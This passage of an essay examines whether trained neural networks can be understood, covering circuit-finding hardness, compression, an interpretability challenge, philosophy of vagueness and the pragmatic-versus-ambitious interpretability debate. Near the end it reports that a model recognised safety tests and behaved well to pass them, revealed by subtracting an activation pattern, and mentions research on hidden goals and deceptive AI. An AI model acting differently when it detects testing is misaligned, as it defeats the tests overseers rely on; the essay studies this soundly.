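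"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and "coNP" is the counterpart of NP in which a "no" is quick to check. Σp2-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is difficult. Someone who claims that a circuit matches the network on every input has to rule out any exception. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can match a network on a test set and then fail elsewhere. They also studied the problem of finding a small part of an input that fixes the output whatever the rest of the input is, which is hard even for a network with a single hidden layer.

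Finding the smallest sufficient circuit remains hard in shallower networks. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't remove the difficulty either, because Adolfi and colleagues ruled out several kinds of approximation. But they found an easier problem, which is to find a circuit that works and one unit in it whose removal breaks it. To see why this is easier, suppose we remove units from the network in any fixed order. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one normally doesn't, so the output must change from right to wrong at some step. We can find such a step in a network of 1,000 units with about ten tests, by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the range that remains. The other units in the resulting circuit may be useless, however. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing automated methods, which remove one component at a time, mostly find circuits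 of this kind.

Such methods can be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the prompts that defined the behaviour markedly changed the circuits one method found.

These results concern the worst case, which includes networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks might be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. A short explanation may also exist even when it is hard to find, just as the two factors of a large number can be very hard to find but easy to check. An explanation also doesn't need the smallest possible circuit. Wang and colleagues learned a lot about how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" without showing that they had found the smallest set of heads that would do.

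### Trained networks contain waste

Networks today contain a lot of waste. In 2015 Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally compressed AlexNet, an image classifier, from 240 megabytes to 6.9 without losing accuracy. They removed the less important connections, made groups of the remaining weights share a value, and stored the result efficiently. SqueezeNet, a different design that Lillicrap and Kording cite, matched AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the parameters.

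But 6.9 megabytes is still about 55 million bits. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that nobody could understand the compressed versions either. Removing waste can even make a network harder to understand if it forces one unit to do several jobs.

It is also uncertain whether training tends towards the simplest solution, as Gyges assumes. Simon and colleagues list this among the field's open questions. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions, but they have made this precise only in very specific settings and disagree on the right measure of simplicity. Gyges could fairly reply that the prediction is about future systems, whose makers will have good commercial reasons to remove waste. The argument therefore depends mainly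 on whether a system with no waste would be impossible to explain.

### Short answers about incompressible systems

A network with incompressible weights can still have a short explanation. In ARC's ten-parameter network, only the signs of the four output weights affect which number it marks. Suppose we keep those signs and choose the weights' digits by tossing a coin four million times. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than four million bits can print the weights. But the same few lines of algebra as before explain why the network marks the right number in every unequal pair.

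Gyges could object that those digits are waste. A program that stores a million coin tosses avoids this objection. Given a whole number from 1 to a million, it outputs the toss with that number, and given a negative number, it outputs 0. No program that does all of this can be much shorter. Yet it outputs 0 for −5 because it checks the sign first, and it outputs 1 for 37 because the 37th toss was heads. Each explanation is short and correct, and lets us answer what-if questions. The only thing we can't shorten is the full list of explanations. So a correct explanation of something a system does need not include the whole system, even if the system has no waste.

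A harder case is a program that stores the same million tosses, takes a list of positions as input, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the tosses at those positions were heads. If the input lists 500,000 positions, changing any one of those tosses would change the output, so a full account of what this output depends on has to include half a million bits. Some behaviour can therefore have no complete explanation much smaller than the system itself. We still understand the program's method, which is to count the heads, and only the data takes long to describe. Lillicrap and Kording similarly suggest that we might divide the brain into compact principles and a large amount of data that nobody can compress.

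We can only find out empirically how much of a language model is like this program. When a model computes 36 + 59, only some of its features matter much, but its choice of the word "clover" in a poem may depend slightly on each of millions of weights.

Allowing errors shortens some explanations far more than others, depending on how much of the behaviour follows a pattern. Suppose a network answers "no" to all but 10,000 of a million yes-or-no questions, with the exceptions scattered at random. An exact list of its answers takes about 81,000 bits, but the one-word description "no" is right 99 per cent of the time, though the exceptions it misses may be the answers that matter most. If the answers are instead like coin tosses, an exact list takes a million bits, and a description that is right 90 per cent of the time still takes about 531,000. A language model probably has some behaviour of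 each kind.

### Solved, with an asterisk

In February 2023, Stephen Casper posted a challenge to test whether researchers could reverse-engineer a network they had not chosen. The network was a small transformer that reads two numbers, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper had trained it on labels from a secret rule and asked people to recover the rule and explain the network's mechanism. The network gave the right label for 98.6 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

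Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained how the network labels its inputs, but did not recover the original rule. They argued that the network had mostly memorised, in compressed form, the shapes that the labels make on a grid. On their account, it adds up contributions from the two input numbers in two different ways and outputs 1 if both totals pass their thresholds. Four lists of 114 numbers were enough to reproduce at least 91.5 per cent of the labels. To test their account, they replaced activations in every way that should make no difference if it were correct, and about 94 per cent of the labels still came out right. They also argued that nobody could feasibly recover the original rule, because the network had not learned it. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with a caveat.

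*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a blog post from later in 2023, prints the rule. It starts a score at zero and then does the following:

- add 3 if x² < 200√y
- subtract 2 if y² < 600√x
- add the remainder when the whole part of x^1.5 is divided by 8, and subtract 5
- add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the score is now below −3

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 4 and y = 50, the score is 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, so the label is 0. For x = 5 and y = 50, it is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the label is 1. The remainder jumps about like this from each x to the next, and a network that has learned how each row of the grid behaves doesn't need to calculate it.

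The post also disputes the earlier explanation. It argues that the network follows a coherent algorithm that gives each value of x one of six patterns, such as "0 and then 1", with up to two points where the label changes. Four of the 1,024 units in the network's ordinary layer were enough to match its output in 98.7 per cent of cases. The network made no mistakes on rows with a single label and the most on rows with two changes, which supports the idea that it finds the rows' patterns easily but places the changes only roughly. The post's writer also set another transformer's weights by hand to follow a similar algorithm, and that transformer reproduced the secret rule perfectly. This shows that the algorithm can work but, as the post acknowledges, not that Casper's network uses it.

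Here a short rule produced the data, and the network learned something else. A network trained on a simple task may therefore not contain the simple solution, and it can be possible to explain the network without recovering the rule. The row-by-row account is still quite compact. Giving each of the 113 rows a pattern and two points of change takes under 2,000 bits, while listing every label takes 12,769. Casper thought the result weakened the hope of learning about the world by studying networks trained on it. I think he was right, because someone who understood this network completely still would not know the rule.

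### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite of what Gyges predicts. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise (do well on inputs they were not trained on). They think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle is true.

Their case starts from the link between generalising and compression. The position of a swinging pendulum follows a pattern, so an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of measurements. Similarly, a network can do well on new inputs only if its training data contains patterns and it has learned some of them. Networks trained on random labels can memorise them but can't generalise, because the labels follow no pattern.

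A list of all 12,769 answers from the network that adds modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits. The 30 per cent used in training take about 26,000 bits. Those answers and the training program are enough to produce almost the whole list, so the network's behaviour must be compressible.

A compressible network may still be hard to understand, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. A language model can generalise well and still have learned a million separate patterns, each simple but together too many for anyone to take in. The argument gives good reason to expect structure in networks, but little basis for judging how much there is or whether people have concepts for it.

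*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) instead draws on the history of biology. The complexity of living things also "seemed irreducible" to the first molecular biologists and neuroscientists, and the paper predicts that fully interpreting networks will take effort comparable to theirs. But biologists have not finished their work, so the comparison is better evidence for steady progress than for complete success.

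### A physics of training

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a general theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It aims to predict coarse quantities, such as averages over many weights or inputs. They also use the image of a map as large as the world, but to argue for leaving out detail, because such a map would be useless.

One of their best examples concerns how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Take a single weight w whose error is ½sw², where s is the sharpness. Each step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w shrinks towards the best value, zero. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w swings further out each time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the sharpness tends to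 rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stay near it. Researchers can explain that it stops there because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but their explanations of why it rises cover only simplified networks.

Theory has also helped engineers choose the step size for training. The best step size normally changes with a network's width, so engineers would have to repeat a very expensive search for each large model. Theorists studied what happens as width grows towards infinity and worked out how to rescale a network so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

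Sometimes the theory describes the inside of a trained network. In a network that sorts images into classes, the final activations for each class tend to gather around one point by the end of training, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. With three classes the points form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have shown that this arrangement minimises the usual error measure when training also applies a small penalty to large weights.

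The best known regularity is that a model's error falls as a power of its size, its data or the computing used to train it. If the power were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21 per cent. No theory can yet reliably predict the actual powers in these scaling laws in realistic settings, so they have to be measured, much like the ratio between a river's width and the size of its bends.

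Similarities between networks are the strongest evidence here against Gyges. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. Their weights differ, so no single network's weights can be essential to explaining why such networks produce that picture. The explanation must lie in something they share, such as their training data. It may still be long, but it isn't a copy of any of the networks.

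Coarse quantities don't explain what a network's activations mean. Simon and colleagues leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, and they admit that functions involving meaning are hard to describe mathematically. Their example is a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels. They say people invented deep learning because they couldn't write one.

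## Can a sharp line be drawn between what is understood and what is not?

Gyges classes the code and mathematics of neural networks as understood and most of what training produces as not understood. Even in that account, the boundary is slightly imprecise. Gyges claims to understand gradient descent "at least moderately well", and describes the few mechanisms that researchers have reverse-engineered as a middle ground. ARC's 432-parameter network also belongs in the middle, since researchers can describe only some of its units.

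A line could fail to be sharp for three different reasons:

- Understanding comes in degrees.
- Understanding has several dimensions, so one person may be ahead in one way and behind in another.
- The word "understood" has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

The fact that understanding comes in degrees doesn't by itself rule out a sharp line. Temperature varies continuously, but 100 °C is still an exact point on the scale. The other two reasons make a sharp line harder to draw.

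### One more error in a million

The usual puzzle about borderline cases is the sorites paradox, and *Vagueness* (Mahtani 2018) gives the standard version. A million suitably arranged grains are a heap. Since "heap" seems to have no sharp boundary, removing one grain can't turn a heap into something that isn't a heap. Removing grains one at a time then leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

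The tolerance of an explanation gives rise to the same puzzle. Suppose a network answers questions with "yes" or "no", and someone's account of how it works predicts its answers:

1. An account that errs on 100 inputs in a million (1 in 10,000) explains the behaviour.
2. If an account that errs on n inputs in a million explains it, so does one that errs on n + 1.
3. So an account that errs on 500,000 inputs in a million explains it.

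An account with 500,000 errors is no more accurate than a coin toss. The argument reaches that point in 499,900 steps, each of which looks harmless.

The second premise must be false, because it also implies that if 100 errors are acceptable, so are 500,000. But in ordinary logic, denying it means there is some number of errors at which an account still explains the behaviour, but with one more error it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes several ways of dealing with this.

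Epistemicists think there is an exact number of errors an account can contain and still explain the behaviour, but that nobody can know it. Suppose it is 8,412. Someone who judged that an account with 8,412 errors explains the behaviour would be right only by luck, since they would have wrongly judged the same about one with 8,413. Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge requires a margin for error, so we can't know where the line is. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that anything could have fixed the number. Epistemicists reply that people overestimate how much of a word's meaning comes from decisions.

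Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making the word "explains" precise. Suppose, for illustration, that the acceptable cut-offs run from 1,000 to 50,000 errors in a million. An account with 100 errors explains the behaviour, because it passes at every cut-off, and one with 500,000 doesn't. For an account with 20,000 errors, which passes at some cut-offs and fails at others, "it explains the behaviour" is neither true nor false. But "there is a number at which accounts stop explaining" is still true, because there is such a number whichever cut-off is chosen. Critics object that supervaluationists assert this sentence and then add that they don't really mean there is a sharp threshold.

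Degree theorists give sentences truth values between 0 and 1. Suppose the value of "this account explains the behaviour" falls steadily from 1 at 1,000 errors to 0 at 50,000. Each extra error then lowers it by about 0.00002. Every step is almost perfectly true, which explains why the second premise is so tempting, but the small drops add up. However, at 25,500 errors the sentence would get 0.5, and by the usual rules the contradiction "it explains the behaviour and it doesn't" would get 0.5 too. The theory also seems to replace one sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between a value of 0.5 and any higher value.

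Under each of these theories, examining a network more closely will not reveal the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes cases that no investigation could settle from cases that are unclear only because of the method being used. Whether GPT-J adds by multiplying cosines is unclear in the second way, and a better experiment could settle it. But no experiment on GPT-2 small could settle whether a circuit that keeps 87 per cent of the model's performance is good enough to count as an explanation.

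Naming a purpose helps, but it doesn't remove the borderline cases. "Tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman" still has them, and so does "understood well enough for use in a hospital". Choosing a number would remove them, but it gives the word a new, sharper meaning, as does declaring that a child is anyone under 18. We judge such a decision by how simple and useful it is and how close it stays to ordinary usage.

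### How good is someone's understanding?

Philosophers of understanding mostly accept that it comes in degrees, but they disagree about what to measure it from. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) measures it from the best possible understanding, which he defines as knowing everything about something and having that knowledge fully connected.

Kelp's example shows why the connections matter. Someone learns from four people, each using a different language, that a sample turned blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the sample is an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. This person hasn't yet put the facts together, so they understand very little despite knowing a good deal. A person who had memorised a network's weights would be in a similar position.

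On this account, we understand something better the closer we get to the ideal. The line between understanding and not understanding depends on the task that the context calls for. We can truly say that someone "understands" something if they know enough to perform that task, assuming they have any other skills it needs. For a small child, answering a few easy multiple-choice questions may be enough.

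Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, doubts that one ideal fits every context, and measures understanding on three scales instead:

- grasp, or how well the person can use a theory to answer questions
- rightness, or how well the theory fits the facts
- justification, or how good the person's reasons are for accepting the theory

The person also has to be willing to rely on the theory, but relying on it more firmly doesn't improve their understanding.

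Baumberger thinks that how much each scale counts depends on the context. Someone who wants reliable projections of regional climate change should accept a model that is harder to use if it resembles the climate more closely. In teaching, a model that students can use is often more important. Suppose two people study how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Ana knows the simple rule and can apply it at once. Ben works from the full record of 26 attention heads and has to look most things up. With invented scores out of 1, they compare like this:

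| | Grasp | Rightness | Justification | Average | Average if rightness counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

If we drew an exact line at 0.68, the weighting would determine whether Ana or Ben counted as understanding the network. Baumberger thinks there is no mechanical way to choose the weights. But we don't need weights to compare two people when one is at least as good on every scale and better on one.

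Hubert and Malfatti (2023) warn that if we look only at what would improve understanding in a given context, we may miss what would improve it all things considered. They prefer to start from an ideal, as Kelp does. An ideal can help us see what is missing from an account of a network, but it doesn't determine how close the account must come to be good enough.

Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, complains that neither Kelp nor Baumberger makes clear whose context counts. Bachmann's answer is that it is the context of the person making the judgement. A father explains the tides to his daughter, answers all her questions, and claims to understand them. That evening a physicist mentions the sun's influence and several other things he didn't know, and he concludes that he doesn't understand the tides. Bachmann thinks he was right both times, because the questions he needed to be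 able to answer had changed.

This helps explain how Hill and Amodei can both sound reasonable about networks. But Bachmann requires more for understanding than satisfying a questioner. The person must also know facts about the subject and how some of them depend on one another, whatever the questioner cares about. Someone who repeats a correct answer without grasping it fails this requirement. The requirement can be modest. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who happily say that they understand why a coffee cup spilled, without knowing any deep principles.

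### Four choices and a line

These points suggest an argument that any sharp line is relative:

1. A criterion for understanding a network's behaviour gives definite verdicts only if it fixes the question, the input distribution, the tolerance and the test.
2. Once these are fixed, the criterion draws a sharp line between accounts that pass and accounts that fail.
3. Nothing in the network selects one way of fixing them.
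4. So every sharp line is relative to somebody's choice.

The trained ten-parameter network shows how much the choices matter. Suppose we explain its behaviour by saying that it always marks the smaller of two numbers. On ARC's usual inputs, this explanation is wrong for about one pair in 13,000, so it passes if we allow 1 error in 10,000 and fails if we allow 1 in 100,000.

Changing the inputs has an even larger effect. The network's mistakes all lie in a thin strip, about 1 part in 2,048 wide, on one side of the line where the two numbers are equal. If we tested the network only on pairs that differ by less than 1 part in 2,048, about half of them would fall in that strip, and the account would be wrong about half the time, even though the weights are the same.

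The first premise applies even to a perfect account, because anyone who demands perfection also makes these choices, by setting the tolerance to zero and including every input and every intervention. Almost no explanation would meet that standard. Even the formula x1 − x0 for the hand-built network would fail, because it doesn't cover what happens if we remove the rule that sets negative numbers to zero.

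A better objection is that the list is too short. We may also have to decide which translations between a network and an algorithm to allow, how much computation an explanation may use, and who must be able to understand it. These can all count as parts of the test if "test" is defined broadly. The objection strengthens the argument because it adds more choices.

The second premise is true only if the criterion contains no vague words. "Errs on at most 100 inputs in a million from this distribution" is exact. "Gives a mechanistic estimate" is not yet exact, because ARC hasn't clearly defined "mechanistic". "Works for the questions that people send to a chatbot" isn't exact, because nobody has a formula for those questions and they change from month to month.

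An exact line can also be hard to apply. If an account's true error rate is 100 in a million, a test on a million random inputs will typically find about 10 more or fewer errors than that. Such a test couldn't reliably distinguish a true rate of 95 in a million from one of 105, so we might not know which account passes. This is ordinary ignorance, which more tests would reduce. The epistemicists' view that there is a sharp but unknown line is correct for a word that someone has made exact.

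Whether the exact criterion deserves the name "understanding" is a separate question. Baumberger uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept has to be exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. It also has to be similar enough to the old one, though the two don't have to agree in every case. By this standard, people can improve on the ordinary notion of understanding, but doing so doesn't reveal what the word meant all along.

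### A threshold that nobody picked?

The third premise is the most open to doubt, because a network's training history might determine the choices for us. Engineers trained the network for a stated objective on particular data, which suggests both a question (why does it do so well on that objective?) and a distribution of inputs. The tolerance is then ARC's threshold for full understanding, which is the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. For the ten-parameter network that number is about 40, and it comes from the training rather than from anyone's choice of a threshold.

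This is the best candidate for a line that doesn't depend on us, and it is much less arbitrary than a round number such as 99 per cent. But to measure surprise, we have to choose a reference class of networks that we could have had instead, and a different choice changes the score, as it did for the logic circuit.

A defender could say that the history also supplies the reference class, because engineers also write down how to draw a network's random starting weights. That rule would be sensible, and it would remove much of the freedom to choose, provided we used the same class to count the optimisation. But somebody still has to choose it over other sensible rules, such as counting every setting a computer can store.

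Even with an agreed reference class, the threshold depends on the question. Another network could have the same ten weights as the trained one but come from a single, extraordinarily lucky random draw. No optimisation selected this network, so its threshold would be zero bits, and the 40-bit explanation that suffices for the trained network would not suffice here. That is reasonable if we want to know why the network is accurate, since the lucky network's accuracy is a coincidence. But if we want to know how it gets from two numbers to an answer, the same algebra fully explains both networks.

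ARC also makes some choices that the history doesn't determine. It explains accuracy rather than the measure of error that training minimised, because the two are closely related. For practical purposes, it compares its estimates with random sampling instead of using the surprise threshold, and generally considers this an easier standard to meet. Both standards are reasonable, but they put the line in different places, and the network with 32 parameters may meet only the easier one.

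So the third premise needs a small correction. For a particular question, a network's history can make one threshold more natural than others, but it can't establish that we should ask that question. People can reasonably ask about a single wrong dose of a medicine, and ARC's threshold has no bearing on that question.

Once we have fixed the four choices, whether an account passes is a fact about the account and the network, not a matter of opinion. In the same way, a train's speed is a fact once we have said whether it is relative to the track or to another train. The choices themselves can also be bad. A tolerance of 1 error in 10 may be fine for a model that suggests film titles, but not for one that recommends drug doses.

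### Five cases

The table applies five of the standards from earlier sections to five cases. Gradient descent is included as a training rule, and the poem is the one about bees that Claude wrote for Gyges. In the first column, we assume that someone has the weights, the input and any random numbers.

| Case | Can people replay it exactly? | Can they foresee results without running it? | Have they confirmed a mechanism? | Does an account meet ARC's threshold? | Can a person grasp the account? |
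| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | Yes | One step, but not the finished network | Yes, people wrote the rule | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| Trained ten-parameter network | Yes | Yes, including its error rate | Yes, by algebra | Plausibly | Yes |
| Modular addition | Yes | Correct sums and some patterns in the scores | The circles, but not how the network combines positions | Not shown | Yes |
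| Addition in a language model | Yes | Most answers, but not the mistakes | The helices, but not the adding step | No | In outline |
| The bee poem | Yes | Subject and metre, but not the lines | No | No | Only general reasons |

Every case passes the first test, so the test can't distinguish between them. People who say "we know exactly how it works" are often relying on this test alone.

The ten-parameter network passes every test, though there is some doubt about ARC's threshold, and the poem fails most of them. These are clear cases in the supervaluationists' sense, because no reasonable standard would reverse the verdicts unless it counted mere replay as understanding. Such cases probably explain why a line like Gyges's looks sharp, since a training rule or a tiny network differs so obviously from a poem that the line's exact position doesn't matter.

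Verdicts differ on the cases in the middle of the table. Researchers agree about the circles in modular addition but not about how a network combines the two positions, so someone can call modular addition understood or not understood without misreading the evidence. ARC lists modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding but gives no surprise score for it.

Whether we understand how GPT-J does addition depends on whether we ask about its correct answers or its errors, because the helix explanation was tested only on sums the model got right. For gradient descent, people completely understand what each step does, but not why taking many steps works.

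The last four cases can be ranked more reliably than they can be divided into understood and not understood. Going down the table from the ten-parameter network, no case does better than the one above it on any test. We can therefore say, without deciding how much each test should count, that people understand the ten-parameter network better than modular addition, modular addition better than addition in a language model, and all three better than the poem. Gradient descent fits this order less neatly because it is a procedure for making networks, not a network.

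### How much explanation does a purpose need?

Researchers have recently debated a closely related question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, came to think that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that errors in even the best tools prevent very confident conclusions about what a model is doing.

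In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses a practical goal, such as preventing models from acting differently during tests, and measures its progress on a smaller task it can try on an existing model.

Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found an activation pattern linked to this recognition by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind comments that "partial understanding sufficed".

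This account was enough to show that a score of zero was misleading, provided the subtraction revealed the misbehaviour and didn't cause it. Google DeepMind names telling the two apart as a core difficulty of such work. Finding out whether the true rate was 8 or 12 per cent would require a better account of what the subtraction does to the rest of the model.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activations. It now asks what a lower but still non-zero error means, and "what error do we need". It learned more from testing practical predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It therefore wants to judge even ambitious projects "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

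A member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied within days, giving a personal opinion. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim to "fully understand how neural networks work" and gives two main reasons. Knowing the mechanism makes it easier to choose between explanations that fit the same outward behaviour, as a debugger shows a programmer things that printed messages would not. It also helps people tell whether a method will keep working on future models, which may be very different.

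According to the essay, the field has no "watertight definition" of full understanding, but this is not what holds it back. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers have thought of, so they use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. The 2022 circuit for finding "Mary" contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the OpenAI team now finds circuits with about half a dozen channels and units. These circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text instead of over sentences from the task. However, the team found them in new models it had trained to have few connections, so the comparison is less direct.

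Neither side claims to know where understanding begins. Google DeepMind wants enough understanding to solve a particular problem within about ten years, while the ambitious side wants an account that will still hold for models nobody has built yet. Much of the dispute is therefore about which purpose to serve. A researcher could accept that the steering experiment was good enough for its purpose and still think that safety will eventually require far more understanding.

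They also disagree about facts, especially how far the ambitious programme can get. In a reply to the OpenAI essay, one reader argues that no person could hold enough detail to answer every question about a model. Taking one question at a time only partly solves the problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. And if the ambitious side settles for answers that are only fairly reliable, the reader doesn't see how its aim differs from the pragmatic one. This is a fair criticism of the word "full", but less so of the research, because circuits can become smaller and pass harder tests without ever being complete.

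The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the pragmatic side: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." The worry is reasonable, because people can solve a task with a method they can't explain. But at least one of Google DeepMind's tasks doesn't have this weakness. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it, which required learning something true about the model.

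Another reader of the OpenAI essay, a mathematician, asked whether explanations might hold only for particular regions of the data, so that separate explanations could cover every relevant input without any single one covering the whole network. Together, these explanations could serve nearly every practical purpose, as long as people could tell which region a new input belongs to.
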